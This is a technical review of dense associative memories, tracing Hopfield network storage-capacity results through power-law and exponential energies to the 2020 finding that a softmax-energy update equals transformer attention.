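# Dense associative memories and their equivalence with transformer attention

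## Hopfield networks, storage capacity and attention: the background

A dense associative memory is a neural network that stores a set of patterns and recovers a whole pattern from a damaged or partial copy. It descends from the Hopfield network of 1982 and replaces one function in that network with a steeper one, which lets it store far more patterns than it has neurons. Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the kind of network behind current large language models, carries information from one part of a text to another. The two ideas developed separately until 2020, when machine-learning researchers showed that one step of recall in a continuous dense associative memory has the same formula as attention. If attention is a kind of recall, theorems about how many patterns such a memory can store should be relevant to transformers, and might be used to count the patterns an attention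 operation "stores". Whether such a count is justified depends on what the theorems measure, and their measures of capacity derive from those used for the classical Hopfield network.

### Recall by content

A content-addressable memory retrieves an item from part of its content, rather than from its address as ordinary computer memory does. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) gave the example of a reference to a physics article by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should retrieve the full entry, and an ideal memory would do so even if the name were misspelt. He proposed using the dynamics of a physical system for this retrieval. A ball with friction rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it starts in. If the valley bottoms can be placed at will, each can represent a stored pattern. A damaged copy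 of a pattern is then a starting point on the slope, and recall is the roll downhill. A state that the dynamics leave unchanged is called a fixed point, and the set of starting states that lead to it is its basin of attraction.

The network has $d$ neurons, each in state $s_i = +1$ or $-1$. (Hopfield himself used 1 and 0. The algebra is cleaner with signs, though the choice affects the numbers, as will appear.) A stored pattern $\xi^\mu$ is a list of $d$ such signs, and there are $N$ of them, numbered by $\mu$. To write them into the network, one sets the coupling between neurons $i$ and $j$ to

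$$J_{ij} = \sum_{\mu=1}^{N} \xi_i^\mu \xi_j^\mu, \qquad J_{ii} = 0.$$

Each pattern adds $+1$ to the coupling of two neurons that have the same sign in it and $-1$ to the coupling of two that differ. In matrix language the couplings are a sum of outer products, one for each pattern, with the diagonal removed. Every coupling carries a contribution from all $N$ patterns, so no single one holds a readable copy of anything. (Whether the later networks still superpose their patterns in this way is a separate matter.)

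Recall goes one neuron at a time. The chosen neuron adds up the states of the others, weighted by its couplings to them, to get its field $h_i = \sum_{j} J_{ij}s_j$, and takes the sign of the result. Then another neuron does the same, and so on until nothing changes. Hopfield showed that this must come to an end by assigning a number, the energy, to every state:

$$E(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

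When neuron $i$ changes from $s_i$ to $s_i'$, the energy changes by $-(s_i' - s_i)h_i$. The rule flips a neuron only when its sign disagrees with its field, so every flip lowers the energy. The network therefore can't return to an earlier state, and because it has finitely many states, it eventually stops. In *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, Dehghani (2026) explains that the proof holds only if the couplings are symmetric and the neurons update one at a time. If all of them update at once, the network can oscillate between two states forever. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is a stored pattern, or that it is the correct one if it is.

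### A recall by hand

Six neurons are enough to show both a success and a failure. We start with patterns A and B below and leave out C for now.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| Pattern B | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Pattern C | + | − | + | − | − | + |
| Cue | − | + | + | − | − | − |

The cue is A with its first neuron flipped. With A and B stored, the couplings of neuron 1 to neurons 2 to 6 are 0, 2, −2, 0 and −2. Multiplying each coupling by the matching neuron's state in the cue and adding the results gives a field of $0 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 6$. The field is positive, so neuron 1 switches to +, which puts the network in state A and lowers the energy from −2 to −14.

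Once the network reaches pattern A, it stays there. The field at neuron 2, for example, is the sum of a contribution from each stored pattern. Pattern A contributes +5, one unit for each of the other five neurons, because they all match A. Pattern B has a minus at neuron 2 and contributes −3. The total is +2, so neuron 2 keeps its plus. The other neurons also keep their values, so A is a fixed point. The −3 is crosstalk, the disturbance that other stored patterns cause when one is recalled.

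Suppose we now store C as well and start from the same cue. Neuron 1 corrects itself as before. But C, like B, has a minus at neuron 2 and contributes −3 there, so the field is now $5 - 3 - 3 = -1$ and the neuron flips away from A. The network comes to rest at (+, −, +, −, −, −), the neuron-by-neuron majority vote of the three patterns. A similar calculation shows that B and C are not fixed points either, so adding C has erased the two patterns already stored without storing C itself. Dehghani gives the majority vote of three random patterns as a standard example of a spurious stable state in large networks, although there, unlike here, its energy is higher than that of a pure pattern.

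### Why the quadratic energy runs out of room

The trouble is easier to see after rewriting the energy. Let $m_\mu = \sum_i \xi_i^\mu s_i$ be the overlap between the current state and pattern $\mu$: it equals $d$ when they coincide and is near zero when they have nothing to do with each other. Up to a constant,

$$E(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{N} m_\mu^2 .$$

Each pattern lowers the energy by half the square of its overlap. The function applied to the overlap, here the square, is called the interaction function $F$.

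Squaring the overlap only weakly favors a stored pattern over states that partly match it. A state with a quarter of its neurons wrong still has an overlap of $d/2$ with the pattern, and so gets a quarter of the full reduction in energy. The slope is also gentle close to the pattern, where flipping one correct neuron raises the pattern's own energy term by $2(d-1)$, only about $4/d$ of its depth. The other patterns affect the same neuron. If every sign in every pattern comes from an independent coin toss, an unrelated pattern has an overlap of order $\sqrt{d}$ with the target, positive or negative, and the disturbances from $N-1$ such patterns add up like the steps of a random walk. In the field of one neuron, the target contributes a signal of $d-1$ and the other patterns contribute crosstalk with a typical size of $\sqrt{(N-1)(d-1)}$, so the ratio of signal to crosstalk is about $\sqrt{d/N}$.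 Once $N$ is a sizeable fraction of $d$, some neurons will receive more crosstalk than signal.

In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, Krotov and Hopfield (2016) attribute the classical network's limited storage capacity to several patterns contributing to the energy at the same order, because the energy falls "too slowly" as the state approaches any one of them. They therefore proposed an interaction function steeper than the square, which was the starting point for dense associative memories.

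### How many patterns, and by what criterion

The storage capacity of a network is the largest number of patterns that it can recall, which depends on what counts as recall and where the patterns come from. *On a Model of Associative Memory with Huge Storage Capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) lists three standard answers for the classical network with coin-toss patterns. The numbers in the last two columns come from putting values of $d$ into the formulas, which hold in the limit of large networks.

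| What recall must achieve | Capacity | $d = 1{,}000$ | $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small share of wrong neurons allowed | $0.138\,d$ | 138 | 138,000 |
| One given pattern exactly stable | $d/(2\ln d)$ | 72 | about 36,000 |
| All patterns exactly stable at once | $d/(4\ln d)$ | 36 | about 18,000 |

The logarithms come from the crosstalk estimate. In large networks the crosstalk follows a bell curve, and the chance that it overwhelms the signal at a given neuron is roughly $e^{-d/(2N)}$. For a whole pattern to be stable, none of its $d$ neurons may fail, so this chance must fall below about $1/d$, and solving for $N$ gives $d/(2\ln d)$. If all $N$ patterns must be stable together, there are $Nd$ chances to fail. Since $\ln(Nd)$ is approximately $2\ln d$, the capacity halves to $d/(4\ln d)$. McEliece and colleagues (1987), in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory*,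 analyzed the problem rigorously with techniques from coding theory. A useful memory must also repair damaged cues, which requires stored patterns to attract nearby states as well as be stable. Komlos and Paturi (1988), in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model*, showed that below $d/(4\ln d)$ patterns, the network corrects a number of errors proportional to $d$, even when an adversary chooses which neurons to corrupt.

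Dehghani credits the figure of 0.138 to Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, who analysed the network with the statistical mechanics of disordered magnets. It does not follow from the crosstalk estimate above, because that estimate considers only a network that sits exactly on a pattern. In a real recall, a few neurons go wrong, their errors add to the crosstalk on the rest, and more go wrong. Up to $0.138d$ patterns, this feedback settles at a state close to the target; beyond that, no such state exists. At the limit itself, the equations that Dehghani reproduces give an overlap of about 97 per cent of its maximum, or one wrong neuron in sixty, so the errors stay small until recall collapses. The derivation rests on the replica method, which is not rigorous. Demircigil and colleagues report that mathematicians have since confirmed a capacity proportional to $d$, but with smaller constants.

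Much of the literature conflates these figures. In the tutorial *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) attribute the $0.14d$ law to Hopfield's 1982 paper. Hopfield actually reported about $0.15d$, from simulations with 30 and 100 neurons. With 5 patterns in 100 neurons, nearly all were stable; with 15, about half ended in states with fewer than five errors and the rest ended in quite different states. His figure therefore rests on a third criterion, that half the patterns are recalled well. He also used neurons with values 0 and 1, and noted that the ±1 version could store twice as much at the same accuracy. Krotov and Hopfield (2016) recover $0.14d$ by requiring the chance of error at a single neuron to stay below 0.5 per cent, a threshold they call arbitrary. (Calculated from the normal distribution, this threshold gives a figure closer to $0.15d$.)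 A different threshold would have given a different number, so the agreement between the three figures is partly luck.

A Hopfield network's storage capacity can depend greatly on whether it is measured by recall or by recognition. Hopfield tested an overloaded network, with 500 patterns in 100 neurons. None of the patterns was stable, so the network could not recall any of them. He could still usually tell a stored pattern from a new one by how quickly the neurons began to flip, which was faster for new patterns.

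Capacity depends just as much on how the patterns are distributed. Hopfield justified using random patterns on the ground that efficiently coded information looks random, but he also tested patterns that resemble each other. He stored seven random patterns in 100 neurons and placed an eighth at a chosen distance from one of them. When the two differed at 30 neurons, both were usually stable. At 20 they remained distinct but shifted, and at 10 they often fused into one. Eight patterns is well under $0.14d$, so the capacity formula would not have predicted these errors. Capacity also depends on the rule for setting the couplings. Krotov and Hopfield mention a modification that removes the correlations between pairs of patterns and raises the capacity to $N = d$. Any claim about how many patterns a memory can hold therefore depends on at least the pattern distribution and the coupling rule.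 Neither is obvious for a transformer, whose vectors are not drawn at random.

### Higher-order couplings in the 1980s

A way past the linear limit was already known in the 1980s. Hopfield's couplings join neurons in pairs, but physicists and information theorists, among them Gardner, Abbott and Arian, and Baldi and Venkatesh, studied networks whose couplings join three or more. Each coupling is still a sum over patterns, but of products of three or more signs. In such networks the number of storable patterns grows faster than the number of neurons. Krotov and Hopfield describe these models as very similar to their own, and the scaling of their own model as in accord with the earlier results. The differences are technical: the older models update a neuron by its field, while Krotov and Hopfield compare the energies of its two possible states, and some of the older models don't allow a neuron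 to appear twice in the same coupling, which changes the constants. Krotov and Hopfield's work in 2016 was new less for the growth in capacity than for using it to connect these networks to deep learning.

A network of $d$ neurons needs on the order of $d^3$ numbers to store a coupling for every triple, compared with $d^2$ for every pair, so part of the extra capacity comes from extra storage.

### Attention

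A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each as a vector of numbers. The context window is the sequence of tokens the transformer can attend to at once. Attention uses content matching to update the vector at one position with information from others.

Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into three new ones. The query $q$ encodes what the position is searching for. The key $k$ is what a query is matched against, and the value $v$ is what a position hands over if the match is good. For a given query, the operation takes the dot product with each of the $N$ keys in view, converts these scores into weights, and returns the weighted sum of the values:

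$$\mathrm{Attention}(q) = \sum_{\mu=1}^{N} w_\mu v_\mu, \qquad w_\mu = \frac{e^{\beta\, k_\mu \cdot q}}{\sum_{\nu=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, k_\nu \cdot q}} .$$

The softmax function produces the weights. It turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and gives the largest score more than its proportional share. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how much more. Transformers normally use $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is now the dimension of the keys. An attention head is one attention operation with its own query, key and value matrices, and a transformer layer runs several heads in parallel. In models that generate text, each position usually attends only to itself and the positions before it.

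Attention resembles the Hopfield network at this level. The query corresponds to the cue, the keys to the stored patterns and the dot product to the overlap, but the weighting differs. When the six-neuron network was in state A, its overlaps with A, B and C were 6, 2 and 2. The quadratic energy weights the pull towards each pattern in proportion to its overlap, so A has 60 per cent of the total weight (before self-couplings are removed). Softmax gives A 72 per cent with $\beta = 1/\sqrt{6}$ and 96 per cent with $\beta = 1$.

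## 2016 and 2017: sharper energy functions and the number of patterns they store

The steeper interaction function that Krotov and Hopfield proposed in 2016 is a higher power of the overlap $m_\mu$, so the energy becomes

$$E(s) = -\sum_{\mu=1}^{N} F(m_\mu), \qquad F(x) = x^n .$$

With $n = 2$ this is the classical network, up to a constant factor. A larger $n$ narrows the valley around each pattern. A state with a quarter of its neurons wrong is a quarter as deep in the valley as the pattern itself when $n = 2$, an eighth as deep when $n = 3$, and less than a millionth as deep when $n = 20$. Each update sets one neuron to whichever value gives the lower energy. Krotov and Hopfield also studied a rectified version, in which $F$ is zero for negative overlaps. This removes a side effect of even powers, which make the exact negative of a pattern as deep a minimum as the pattern itself.

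### Four patterns in three neurons

Their smallest example is the logical operation XOR, whose output is + when exactly one of its two inputs is +. Two neurons hold the inputs, a third holds the output, and the four lines of the truth table are the stored patterns: (−, −, −), (−, +, +), (+, −, +) and (+, +, −). Any two of these have an overlap of −1. A state that matches a stored pattern therefore has overlaps of 3, −1, −1 and −1 with the four patterns. Each of the four remaining states has overlaps of −3, 1, 1 and 1.

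The squares of these numbers add up to 12 in both cases, so the classical energy is the same in all eight states and can't be used to find the right answers. The cubes add up to 24 for a stored line and −24 for any other state. With $n = 3$, one can therefore fix the two inputs, let the output neuron move to the lower energy, and read off the correct result. The same method works for every odd power from 3 upwards but fails for every even power. The rectified energy works from $n = 2$, because its sum is 9 for a stored line and 3 for any other state.

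Four patterns in three neurons is far beyond the classical limit, but this network can't correct errors. Each unstored state is one flip away from three stored patterns, so if all three neurons can change, the network has no way to determine which pattern was intended. In larger networks too, packing patterns more closely leaves less room for errors around each one.

### The capacity for random patterns

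For coin-toss patterns, the capacity follows from the cost of flipping one neuron. Let the network sit exactly on pattern 1 and consider neuron $i$. Write $R_\mu = \sum_{j \neq i} \xi_j^\mu \xi_j^1$ for the overlap of pattern $\mu$ with pattern 1 on the other $d-1$ neurons, and $\varepsilon_\mu = \xi_i^\mu \xi_i^1$ for their agreement (+1) or disagreement (−1) at neuron $i$ itself. Flipping neuron $i$ raises the energy by

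$$\Delta E = \sum_{\mu=1}^{N} \Big[ (R_\mu + \varepsilon_\mu)^n - (R_\mu - \varepsilon_\mu)^n \Big].$$

If $\Delta E$ is positive, the neuron stays where it is.

Pattern 1 contributes $d^n - (d-2)^n$, which is close to $2n\,d^{n-1}$ when $d$ is large. This energy gap keeps the neuron from flipping. Every other pattern contributes approximately $2n\,\varepsilon_\mu R_\mu^{n-1}$. Since $\varepsilon_\mu$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, independent of $R_\mu$, these contributions average to zero, and the mean of $\Delta E$ is the gap.

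Their spread depends on $R_\mu$, a sum of $d-1$ coin tosses, which approximately follows a normal distribution with variance $d$. The average of $R_\mu^{2n-2}$ is then $(2n-3)!!\,d^{n-1}$. The double factorial is the product of the odd numbers up to $2n-3$, so it equals 1, 3, 15 and 105 for $n$ = 2, 3, 4 and 5. The $N-1$ other patterns are independent, so their variances add:

$$\Sigma^2 = 4n^2\,(2n-3)!!\,(N-1)\,d^{n-1}.$$

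Dividing the gap by the typical size of the crosstalk gives the signal-to-crosstalk ratio,

$$z = \frac{2n\,d^{n-1}}{\Sigma} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d^{n-1}}{(2n-3)!!\,N}} ,$$

which for $n = 2$ is the classical $\sqrt{d/N}$. The neuron flips if the crosstalk is negative and larger than the gap. With many patterns the crosstalk is close to normal, so the probability of a flip is the area of a bell curve beyond $z$ standard deviations:

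$$P_{\text{error}} = \int_z^\infty \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx \;\approx\; \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{z\sqrt{2\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{(2n-3)!!\,N}{2\pi\,d^{n-1}}}\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^{n-1}}{2(2n-3)!!\,N}\right).$$

Different limits on this probability give different capacities. Krotov and Hopfield's arbitrary threshold of 0.5 per cent requires $z$ to be at least 2.58, so that

$$N \approx \frac{0.15}{(2n-3)!!}\,d^{n-1}.$$

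Exact stability of one given pattern, which again needs an error probability below about $1/d$, requires $z^2 = 2\ln d$ and gives

$$N \approx \frac{d^{n-1}}{2\,(2n-3)!!\,\ln d}.$$

Requiring all patterns to be stable at once divides the last figure by $n$, because $\ln(Nd)$ is now about $n\ln d$. For 100 neurons the formulas give these numbers:

| $n$ | 0.5% of neurons unstable | One given pattern exactly stable | All patterns exactly stable |
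|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| 3 | 502 | 362 | 121 |
| 4 | about 10,000 | 7,238 | about 1,800 |
| 5 | about 144,000 | about 103,000 | about 21,000 |

In the first two columns of capacities, raising the power from $n$ to $n+1$ multiplies the number of patterns by $d/(2n-1)$, a factor that shrinks as $n$ grows. "Exactly stable" holds only in the limit of large $d$. With 100 neurons and 362 patterns at $n = 3$, each neuron has a 0.12 per cent chance of flipping, and about one pattern in nine has at least one unstable neuron.

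Krotov and Hopfield tested the formula by storing 2,000 random patterns in 100 neurons and running the network from 10,000 random starting states. With $n = 2$ and $n = 3$ the network was over capacity and failed to recover the patterns. With $n = 4$ the final states clustered sharply at a perfect match, and from $n = 5$ upwards all 10,000 runs ended in a stored pattern. In further simulations, with $n = 3$ and between 50 and 200 neurons, they looked for the number of patterns at which half the runs ended exactly in one of them, and this number followed the no-errors formula. Both experiments counted a run as successful if it reached any stored pattern, so they show that spurious resting places had become rare, but not how much damage to a particular pattern the network can correct.

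### From estimate to proof

The derivation assumes that the bell curve remains accurate far out in its tail, where the probabilities are of order $1/d$. Demircigil and colleagues expected a rigorous proof for Krotov and Hopfield's update rule to be rather involved, because the difference of two $n$-th powers contains many terms. They proved the result for a closely related rule that keeps only the leading one:

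$$s_i \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{\mu=1}^{N} \xi_i^\mu\, m_\mu^{\,n-1}\Big).$$

Demircigil and colleagues bound the probability that crosstalk exceeds the signal by averaging an exponential of the crosstalk, which gives much tighter bounds on rare events than the variance alone. They use a separate argument for the rare patterns whose overlap with the target is well above $\sqrt{d}$. For all others, the moments of the overlap are no larger than those of a normal variable, which gives the factor $(2n-3)!!$. They prove that a given pattern is stable, with a probability approaching 1, if $N = d^{n-1}/(c_n \ln d)$ and $c_n$ is any constant greater than $2(2n-3)!!$, the constant in Krotov and Hopfield's estimate. For the capacity that tolerates small errors, Demircigil and colleagues cite a 1988 proof by Newman.

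Mimura, Sumikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Dense Associative Memory*, calculated how the constant in the storage capacity changes in the models of Gardner and Abbott, where no neuron appears twice in a coupling. In these older models, $(n-1)!$ replaces $(2n-3)!!$, so for $n = 4$ the crosstalk variance has a factor of 6 instead of 15, and the network stores two and a half times as many patterns. The distribution of the patterns can even change the power of $d$ in the capacity. For sparse patterns, *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) gives a natural scale of $d^n/(\ln d)^n$ at interaction order $n$, larger by almost a factor of $d$, although each sparse pattern carries less information than a coin-toss pattern. This result does not establish that all the patterns are stable together or that the network can repair damaged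 ones.

### Starting from a damaged pattern

Mimura and colleagues did study repair. They analyzed the power-law network in the limit of many neurons, with all neurons updating at once, and obtained an exact but complicated description in which each state depends on earlier ones. Dropping that dependence leaves a simple formula. If $r$ is the overlap with the target as a fraction of its maximum, one update changes it to

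$$r' = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{r^{\,n-1}}{\sqrt{2a}}\right), \qquad a = \frac{(2n-3)!!\,N}{d^{n-1}} .$$

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 toward 1 as its argument grows from 0, and $a$ measures how full the network is. Recall succeeds if repeated updates bring $r$ close to 1.

In the formula, damage to the cue weakens the signal by a factor of $r^{n-1}$ but leaves the crosstalk unchanged. A steep interaction function is therefore sensitive to small errors. If one neuron in a hundred is wrong, $r$ is 0.98, and the signal keeps 94 per cent of its strength at $n = 4$ but only 68 per cent at $n = 20$. In the classical network, the crosstalk also changes as recall proceeds. It does not for $n \geq 3$, so Mimura and colleagues expect fewer recalls to begin well and then fail.

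This sensitivity determines the load at which recall fails completely. Mimura and colleagues put that load at $a = 0.252$ for $n = 3$, 0.197 for $n = 4$, 0.147 for $n = 7$ and 0.105 for $n = 20$. The single-flip derivation gives 0.15 for every $n$ at the 0.5 per cent threshold, and the tutorial by Krotov and colleagues describes that limit as exactly where recall breaks. By Mimura and colleagues' formula, a network with $n = 3$ still recalls well beyond that limit, though with more errors, while one with $n = 20$ fails before reaching it.

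The formula also gives the amount of damage a network can repair, which depends on the smallest starting overlap from which $r$ rises. At $a = 0.109$, the load at which a given pattern is exactly stable in 100 neurons, a network with $n = 3$ stores 362 patterns and can start with up to 28 per cent of its neurons wrong. With $n = 4$, the network stores 7,238 patterns, but the limit drops to 15 per cent. If the $n = 4$ network stores only 362 patterns, it can tolerate 35 per cent. A sharper energy can therefore provide more patterns or better repair, but filling the network to its new capacity reduces the damage it can repair.

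### An exponential interaction function

Demircigil and colleagues then asked what happens as $n$ goes to infinity, and replaced the power with $F(x) = e^x$. Albanese, Alessandrelli and colleagues (2025), in *Yet another exponential Hopfield model*, offer an intuition for why the capacity should then outgrow any fixed power of $d$. An exponential is a sum of all the powers, so the network combines couplings of every order.

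The theorem concerns $N = e^{\alpha d} + 1$ coin-toss patterns. To make a cue, one takes a stored pattern and flips a fraction $\rho$ of its neurons, chosen at random, with $\rho$ below one half. Every neuron then gets one update. The probability that any neuron comes out wrong, for any of the patterns, goes to zero as $d$ grows, provided that

$$\alpha < \frac{I(1-2\rho)}{2}, \qquad I(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1+x)\ln(1+x) + (1-x)\ln(1-x)\big].$$

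The function $I$ measures how rare a large overlap is. The probability that a random pattern has an overlap of at least $xd$ with a given state is roughly $e^{-d\,I(x)}$. The function is zero at $x = 0$, because half of all patterns have a positive overlap, and $\ln 2$ at $x = 1$, because the chance of a complete match is $2^{-d}$.

The proof again compares signal with crosstalk. A cue with $\rho d$ wrong neurons has an overlap of $(1-2\rho)d$ with its target, so the signal is of order $e^{(1-2\rho)d}$, and it always pushes the neuron towards the correct value. The crosstalk is at most a constant times $\sum_{\mu \geq 2} e^{m_\mu}$. One rival pattern can match the signal only if its overlap with the cue is also about $(1-2\rho)d$, which has a probability of roughly $e^{-d\,I(1-2\rho)}$. There are $N$ possible targets, almost as many rivals for each, and $d$ neurons to get right. The total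 chance of failure is therefore at most about

$$d\,N^2\,e^{-d\,I(1-2\rho)} \approx d\,e^{(2\alpha - I(1-2\rho))\,d},$$

and this vanishes if $2\alpha$ is smaller than $I(1-2\rho)$. The factor of one half in the theorem comes from counting pairs of patterns.

Many weaker rivals might still add up to a strong one. Around $e^{(\alpha - I(x))d}$ patterns have an overlap near $xd$, and each contributes $e^{xd}$. Even with $2^{d/2}$ patterns, the sum over all such groups comes to only about $e^{0.78d}$, compared with a signal of $e^{d}$ from an undamaged cue. (The published proof uses a cruder bound here, and one line of it confuses $I$ with its inverse. As written, the argument breaks down near the limit for cues with only a few per cent of errors. Counting group by group, as above, closes the gap, so the theorem should stand.)

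Putting numbers into the condition gives the following limits.

| Share of neurons wrong, $\rho$ | Limit on $\alpha$ | $N$ for $d = 100$ | $N$ for $d = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.347 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | $3 \times 10^{150}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.184 | $9.8 \times 10^{7}$ | $8 \times 10^{79}$ |
| 0.25 | 0.065 | about 690 | $3 \times 10^{28}$ |
| 0.4 | 0.010 | 3 | about 24,000 |

For 100 neurons, these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates and carry no guarantee. At the limit, the upper bound on the probability of failure is $d$, which is too large to be informative. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent means storing a hundredth as many patterns.

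### Whether the basins survive

Two descriptions of this result seem to contradict each other. Demircigil and colleagues claim that the basins of attraction are "almost as large as in the standard Hopfield model". *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a continuous version of the exponential network, states that with $2^{d/2}$ patterns all of them are fixed points "but the radius of attraction vanishes".

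Both claims follow from the table, but from different rows. The number $2^{d/2}$ comes from the first row, where $\alpha$ is at its maximum of $(\ln 2)/2$ and the theorem allows no wrong neurons. The claim about large basins comes from the other rows. For any share of errors below one half, some positive $\alpha$ satisfies the condition, so the network can hold exponentially many patterns and still correct a number of errors proportional to $d$, as the classical network does below its own limit. But it can't hold $2^{d/2}$ patterns and also correct errors in 25 per cent of each pattern's neurons. For 100 neurons, correcting that many errors reduces the capacity from $10^{15}$ patterns to about 700.

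The vanishing radius also needs qualifying, because the theorem requires the network to restore every pattern. Krotov and colleagues point out that $2^{d/2}$ is the square root of the number of possible states. As in the birthday problem, random patterns begin to coincide at about this number. With 100 neurons, $2^{50}$ random patterns include, on average, 0.5 identical pairs and about 50 pairs that differ in one neuron. Those patterns have no room around them for errors, whatever the network does. A typical pattern differs from its nearest neighbor in about 11 per cent of the neurons, and the same counting suggests that the network can still restore it from up to about 11 per cent of random errors.

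If only a typical pattern must be recovered, the count no longer includes the $N$ possible targets, and the number of patterns that can be stored and still recovered from damaged cues is roughly squared. For 100 neurons, this number rises from $10^8$ to $10^{16}$ with a tenth of the neurons wrong, and from 700 to nearly half a million with a quarter wrong. Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, also use separate thresholds for a typical pattern and for all patterns, in networks with continuous-valued patterns. Dehghani notes that basins in general also depend on how the cues are drawn. Demircigil and colleagues flip neurons at random, which is a milder test than letting an adversary choose them.

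Albanese and colleagues estimated how many patterns a network can store if only a given one must be stable, using an energy that leads to the same update rule as $F(x) = e^x$. Like Krotov and Hopfield, they compared the mean and variance of the signal and crosstalk. They found that an undamaged pattern stays stable among approximately $1.96^d$ others, up to a logarithmic factor, compared with $2^{d/2}$, or about $1.41^d$, when all patterns must be stable. Multiplying the exponent by a constant brings the base closer to 2, but for any fixed constant the patterns still fill a vanishing share of the states. In a simulation with 22 neurons and about 140,000 patterns, a network started on a pattern still matched it almost perfectly after one update. Those patterns take up 3 per cent of all $2^{22}$ states, so a pattern has on average 0.7 others a single flip away, and the network can repair almost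 no damage.

For damaged cues, their estimate remains exponential as long as fewer than 33 per cent of the neurons are wrong, but it is too high. With 100 neurons and a quarter of them wrong, their formula allows about 26 million patterns. The correct pattern matches such a cue at 75 neurons. A random pattern matches at 75 or more with a probability of $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$, so about seven of the 26 million would be at least as close to the cue as the correct one, and no rule based on overlap could reliably choose the correct pattern. The error seems to come from averaging the signal over cues, because a few lightly damaged cues dominate the average of an exponential. It does not affect their finding that capacity falls as the damage grows, which agrees with the theorem.

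### Learned patterns and handwritten digits

All these capacities are for random binary patterns stored directly in the network. Krotov and Hopfield also let a network learn its own patterns from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The network had one neuron for each of the 784 pixels and one for each of the ten digits. Its 2,000 stored patterns began as random vectors, and training adjusted them to reduce classification errors, so they were not copies of the training images.

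To classify an image, the network held the pixel neurons fixed, started the ten digit neurons in the "off" state and updated them once. The digit neuron with the highest output gave the answer. This is recall only in a weak sense, because the label was the only missing part of the pattern and the network stopped after one update instead of running until its state settled.

A single update of this kind has the same form as an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer. If $v$ is the image and the digit neurons start close to zero, expanding the energy difference to first order gives the output of digit neuron $c$ as

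$$g\Big(\sum_{\mu=1}^{N} \xi_c^\mu\, f\big(\textstyle\sum_i \xi_i^\mu v_i\big)\Big), \qquad f = F',$$

where $g$ is a smooth version of the sign function. Each stored pattern becomes a hidden unit, a neuron that is not part of the recalled pattern. The pixel part of the pattern supplies the unit's incoming weights and the label part its outgoing ones. The unit's response to its input is the derivative of the interaction function. With the rectified energy and $n = 2$, this derivative is the rectified linear unit, then the most common choice in deep learning, while $n = 3$ gives a rectified parabola. Networks with $n = 2$ reached error rates of about 1.6 per cent, in line with the best published results for comparable training methods, and every network with $n = 3$ did slightly better. Training first brought the error below 2 per cent after 158 to 262 passes through the data with $n = 3$,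 compared with 179 to 312 with $n = 2$. The ranges overlap, and Krotov and Hopfield themselves did not consider the gain in speed large for so small a data set.

Changing $n$ had a larger effect on what the stored patterns contained. With $n$ at 2 or 3, hardly any looked like a digit. They resembled features, fragments of pen strokes that could belong to several digits, and the label parts of most patterns supported three to five different digits. With $n = 20$, many were recognizable digits, and with $n = 30$, most were prototypes, whole digits or large parts of them. At $n = 30$, the label parts of more than 40 per cent of the patterns supported only one digit.

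The sharpness of the energy explains this change. A pattern whose overlap with the image is 90 per cent of the best one's contributes 81 per cent as much energy at $n = 2$, but only 4 per cent at $n = 30$. At low powers, many patterns contribute to each decision, and the information about a digit can be spread over them. When the power is high, the closest pattern determines the decision almost alone, so it must contain everything needed to recognize the digit. Krotov and Hopfield checked this by counting, for each test image, the patterns that contributed at least 90 per cent as much to the decision as the leading one. At $n = 30$, only the leading pattern met this threshold for more than 8,000 of the 10,000 images. Accuracy remained competitive at $n = 20$, so the two ways of storing digits worked about equally well on this task.

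Krotov and Hopfield used the random-pattern capacity to explain good performance only at large $n$, where an image starts close to one prototype and a single update usually completes the recall. They expected the capacity for correlated patterns to be different but still grow rapidly with $n$, and did not calculate it. It is unclear what this capacity would measure at small $n$, because the network has 2,000 stored patterns at every $n$, but at $n = 2$ no single pattern is a memory of a digit.

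## 2020: a softmax energy whose single update is attention

The networks of 2016 and 2017 have binary neurons, but deep networks learn by gradient descent, which needs functions that change smoothly with their inputs. Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential network of Demircigil and colleagues to real-valued patterns and states so that it could serve as a layer in a deep network. The update rule they derived is the attention formula that transformers had used since 2017.

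### From the exponential energy to the softmax energy

The exponential energy is $-\sum_\mu e^{m_\mu}$, with overlaps $m_\mu = \xi^\mu \cdot s$. Ramsauer and colleagues took the logarithm of the sum, with an inverse temperature $\beta$, and added half the squared length of the state:

$$E(s) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_{\mu=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, \xi^\mu \cdot s} + \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|^2 + C .$$

The constant $C = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln N + \frac{1}{2}M^2$, where $M$ is the length of the longest pattern, keeps the energy from falling below zero and has no effect on recall.

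A binary state always has length $\sqrt{d}$, but a real-valued state could lower the first term without limit by moving ever further in the direction of a pattern. The quadratic term prevents this by raising the energy of long states. This works only because the first term uses the logarithm of the original sum. The logarithm grows at most in proportion to the state's length, while the sum itself grows exponentially and would outweigh any quadratic.

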